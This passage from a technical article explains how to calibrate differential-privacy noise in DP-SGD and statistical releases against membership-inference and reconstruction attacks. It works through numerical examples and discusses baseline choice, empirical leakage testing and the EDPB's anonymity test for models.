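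The training data contained several paraphrases of each example, and the guarantee covers only one example at a time. This may partly explain why so much leaked at ε = 8, but not why the versions differed, since they all used the same data.

Leakage rose with all three settings, most strongly with the learning rate. Developers often raise these settings to make a DP-SGD model more accurate, so tuning for accuracy at a fixed ε can increase leakage. For a given amount of computation, Hu and colleagues recommend larger batches and fewer steps. If the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is fixed, they recommend a lower learning rate.

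Hu and colleagues used a canary test to calculate a lower bound on each version's ε, but the bounds had almost no correlation (−0.13) with how much the versions revealed, so the test wouldn't have identified the leakiest ones. A regulator who found one model safe at ε = 8 therefore couldn't assume that another model would be safe at ε = 8, or even at ε = 4. Where the main privacy risks are known, Hu and colleagues recommend setting separate limits on the formal guarantee and on measured leakage.

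### A worked calibration

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 100 full-batch steps of DP-SGD. If neighbouring datasets differ by one added record, the limit from the trade-off function is

$$\text{success probability} \le \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{10}{\sigma}\right),$$

where 10 is the square root of the number of steps. Some software instead compares datasets in which one record replaces another. The two records can pull the gradient in opposite directions, so the 10 becomes 20. A developer who confuses the two conventions can get the noise wrong by a factor of two.

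If the attacker has narrowed the target down to ten equally likely candidates, κ is 0.1, and σ = 10 limits success to 39 per cent. To lower the limit to 25 per cent, the developer needs a σ of at least about 16.5, because Φ⁻¹(0.25) is −0.674 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.282, so 10/σ can be at most 0.607.

With 1,000 candidates, the same 25 per cent limit requires a σ of only about 4.1. But this attacker's baseline is 0.1 per cent, so the release could make a correct guess 250 times as likely. At δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, the two noise levels correspond to ε of about 2.5 and 13.

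The table shows the σ needed to meet three targets. They all require the same noise when there are ten candidates, but not otherwise.

| Target | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of at most 25% | Impossible | 16.5 | 4.1 |
| Gain of at most 15 points | 26.0 | 16.5 | 4.9 |
| At most 2.5 times the baseline | No noise needed | 16.5 | 35.3 |

With two candidates, an attacker can guess correctly half the time without the release, so no amount of noise can meet the success target of 25 per cent. The ratio target allows any success rate, because 2.5 times 50 per cent is more than 100 per cent. With 1,000 candidates, the ratio target requires more than eight times as much noise as the success target, because it must keep the attacker from being right more than 0.25 per cent of the time.

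The gain target gives the most sensible results across these cases, but the noise it requires still depends on the number of candidates. The developer can avoid this by limiting the gain for every possible baseline. The largest gain is 2Φ(5/σ) − 1, so keeping it to 15 points requires a σ of about 26.4. This is slightly more than the two-candidate case requires and 60 per cent more than the ten-candidate case requires.

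This noise may greatly reduce accuracy. Hayes and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which also used 100 full-batch steps but only 500 photographs, was 27 points less accurate at ε = 1 (σ about 37) than at ε = 10 (σ about 5). A σ of 26.4 would probably have caused much of that loss. The loss would be smaller with far more records, because DP-SGD adds the noise to the sum of all the gradients, so each record's share of the noise shrinks as the dataset grows.

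### When the assumed baseline is wrong

The attacker may know more than the developer expects. Suppose the developer assumes 1,000 candidates and chooses σ = 4.1, but the attacker learns the target's age and postcode and narrows the list to ten. The limit on the attacker's success rate rises from 25 to about 87 per cent, or to 99 per cent if only two candidates remain. Even with σ = 16.5, an attacker with two candidates could be right up to 73 per cent of the time.

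An organisation could also choose a convenient baseline on purpose. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, call this "baseline gaming" and say that organisations must justify the baseline they use. For a model trained on medical records, they suggest considering different attackers, such as a marketer with no particular target, who might guess someone's HIV status from how common HIV is in the population, and a journalist, who might use public information about a particular patient. A developer who can't defend one baseline should use the limit that covers all possible baselines.

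That limit also covers an attacker who knows something specific about the target, as long as the developer measures the gain over what the attacker could have guessed with that knowledge. If the attacker is already 60 per cent sure of someone's diagnosis, a 15-point limit means that they can be right at most 75 per cent of the time after the release.

A gain target can still mislead when the secret is rare. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, guessing that everyone is healthy is right 99.99 per cent of the time, so an attack that identified every patient would add only 0.01 percentage points. For a rare condition, the developer should instead limit the share of patients an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only a few healthy people. At σ = 26.4, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of healthy people can correctly flag at most about 1 per cent of patients. This calculation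 uses the replacement convention because the attacker compares a dataset in which the person is ill with one in which they are healthy.

The developer must also decide whose data the limit protects. Differential privacy protects unusual records as well as typical ones. However, the usual calculation covers one record, and a person may have several. If someone has three, the 10 in the formula can become 30. With σ = 16.5 and ten candidates, the limit then rises from 25 to 71 per cent. Kulynych and colleagues note that for language models trained on internet text, it is often practical to protect only single documents, although one person's details may appear in many of them.

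### Calibrating directly to attack success

Developers usually choose ε first and then convert it into an attack success rate. This wastes accuracy, because a single pair of ε and δ only partly describes the noise, so the conversion must assume the worst case. In the worked example with ten candidates, σ = 16.5 limits the attack's success rate to 25 per cent. Someone who knew just that ε was about 2.5 and δ was 10<sup>−5</sup> could only rule out success rates above about 92 per cent. To guarantee 25 per cent from ε alone, the developer would need a σ of about 40.

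Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, leave out the conversion:

1. Choose the highest acceptable attack success.
2. Calculate the full trade-off function for a trial value of σ.
3. Read off the limit on attack success.
4. Increase σ if the limit is too high and reduce it if there is room to spare. Repeat until σ is as small as the target allows.

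For DP-SGD with 10,000 steps, the search takes about a minute on an ordinary computer. Kulynych and colleagues set targets for membership inference and used the method to train GPT-2, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of short texts. For the same calculated risk, accuracy was up to about 18 percentage points higher than when they started from ε.

Kulynych and colleagues also found a problem with one popular target, the largest possible difference between an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. Two kinds of noise can have the same largest difference, while one of them allows many more confident identifications. With a target of 50 points, choosing the noise by this target instead of through ε could in theory raise the true-positive rate by about 30 points at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, though the increase is smaller for Gaussian noise. They therefore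 recommend limiting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent.

This advice also applies to reconstruction, because κ takes the place of the false-positive rate in the limit on success. A developer who limits the true-positive rate to 10 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent also limits reconstruction success to 10 per cent for an attacker with 100 equally likely candidates.

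In their 2025 paper, Kulynych and colleagues applied the approach to reconstruction. They trained GPT-2 on the same kind of task with a target of at most 15 points of gain for any baseline. Their way of calculating the limit required about 20 per cent less noise than Balle and colleagues' older method, and accuracy rose from 52 to 70 per cent. The improvement came entirely from a more precise calculation, so the model still met the leakage target. But the task has two possible answers, so 52 per cent was barely better than guessing. The same reduction in noise may help much less where a model already works well.

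They also recalculated the risk from the 2020 census. For the state-level data, a simple conversion from ε allowed a gain of more than 99 points, Balle and colleagues' method allowed 73, and their own allowed 52. Even a gain of 52 points would mean a very damaging attack, although the figure doesn't show that such an attack exists. Their code is available as a free Python package, *riskcal*.

### Calibrating to reconstruction advantage

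Guerra-Balboa and colleagues (2026) calibrate noise to reconstruction advantage, which measures how much better the same attack does with the target's record than without it. The developer specifies which information is private, what the attacker already knows and how likely each possible record is, then calculates the largest advantage and solves for the noise. If the developer doesn't know how likely the records are, the calculation should use the worst case, typically an attacker choosing between the two records that are easiest to tell apart.

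With generalised randomised response, limiting the advantage to 10 points requires an ε of at most 0.41 for a yes/no question and at most 2.5 for a question with 100 equally likely answers. A single ε for the whole questionnaire would therefore add too much noise to some answers or too little to others.

The method can also account for how the noise affects particular values. Suppose an agency publishes a total with Laplace noise, a standard choice for differentially private statistics. The attacker knows everyone's value except one person's, which is equally likely to be any of ten evenly spaced values. The agency wants to limit the attacker's success to 20 per cent, 10 percentage points above the baseline.

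The general limit based on κ requires ε = 0.69 because it treats every pair of values as being as easy to tell apart as the lowest and the highest. The formula for reconstruction advantage allows ε = 2.1 because it accounts for neighbouring values being much harder to tell apart. The agency can therefore use about a third as much noise.

But if the attacker has already ruled out everything except the lowest and highest values, ε = 2.1 lets them guess correctly 83 per cent of the time, a gain of 33 points. Adding less noise is safe only if the agency has correctly described what the attacker knows.

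Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' worst-case limit compares an attack's success with its success when the target's record is replaced with someone else's. The one in Kulynych and colleagues' 2025 paper compares an attack's success with that of the best guess possible without the release, so the two limits aren't interchangeable. In the worked example, σ = 26.4 limits the gain over the best guess to 15 points, but the worst-case limit on reconstruction advantage is about 29 points. A developer who publishes a target should say which comparison the target uses.

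If the aim is to limit how many people an attacker can expose, the developer can use Swanberg and colleagues' method. When δ = 0 and an attacker has a baseline success rate of *p* for one person, their limit on the success rate after seeing the release is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p}.$$

With ε = 1 and *p* = 0.1, this is 23 per cent. If 1,000 people have independent records and the same baseline, an attacker without the release would guess correctly for 100 of them on average. With the release, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the attacker guesses correctly for no more than roughly 254.

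### When no theoretical limit exists

For many releases, no theorem gives a useful limit. Examples include tables with suppressed cells, records from an ordinary synthetic-data generator and models trained without noise. The developer then has only the results of attacks, and has to allow for both sampling error and better attacks. A reasonable procedure is to:

1. run the strongest available attack on targets that the tester did not use to choose or tune it, and score the most exposed group separately
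2. calculate the gain over comparable people outside the data, and take the upper end of its confidence interval
3. add a margin for attacks that nobody has tried, and write down the reason for its size
4. compare the total with the target, and change the release if it is too high.

Suppose the most exposed group contains 400 people, and the attack reconstructs 24 of their records (6 per cent). It also succeeds for 8 of 400 similar people outside the data (2 per cent). The gain is 4 points, and the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 6.7 points. If the developer doubles that upper figure to allow for better attacks, it becomes 13.4 points, which meets a target of 15.

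The choice of margin largely decides the outcome. Aerni and colleagues' stricter membership tests typically found about ten times as much leakage as the standard test. With a tenfold margin, 6.7 points becomes 67, and the release fails. No formula gives the right margin, but a developer can better justify a small margin after trying several different attacks, adapting them to the release and seeing the results level off.

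Passing this test does not guarantee that leakage will stay below the target. The confidence interval covers only sampling error, and the margin is a judgement about attacks that don't exist yet. The developer should say so when publishing the result, and avoid wording such as "at most 13.4 per cent of people are at risk". If a successful attack would cause severe harm, a method with a theoretical limit on leakage is safer, even if it makes the release less accurate.

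### What regulators ask for

EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to show that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy regulators, set two conditions for this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued at the request of the Irish regulator. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not.

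The EDPB doesn't define "insignificant" as a number, and regulators judge each case separately, but its wording favours some targets over others. The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough if a few people are badly exposed. The assessment must also cover all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the time and money needed, the technology available and any other information that could help to identify people. This seems closer to assuming a realistic attacker than an informed adversary who knows every record except one.

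The opinion allows the amount of testing to vary with who can access the model. Regulators may expect a publicly available model to withstand a wider range of attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. They should also consider people who might gain access without permission, so a developer can't rely entirely on plans to keep the model private.

Regulators will also look at how the developer trained the model, including whether they used differential privacy or regularisation. The EDPB doesn't treat any such measure as conclusive. Hu and colleagues' results at equal ε and Buzaglo and colleagues' results on weight decay justify this caution.

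When France's data protection regulator assessed Anonymeter, it likewise left organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the US, the 2026 ban on noise means the Census Bureau would have to meet any leakage target by publishing less detail.

A developer relying on the EDPB's test must therefore propose and defend a number. Suppose they limit the chance of extracting any one person's data to one in 10,000. Even if that risk seems insignificant for each person, an attacker could expect to extract data about 1,000 people if the training data covered ten million and each faced that risk. The developer should report both figures, along with the attacker and baseline they assumed.
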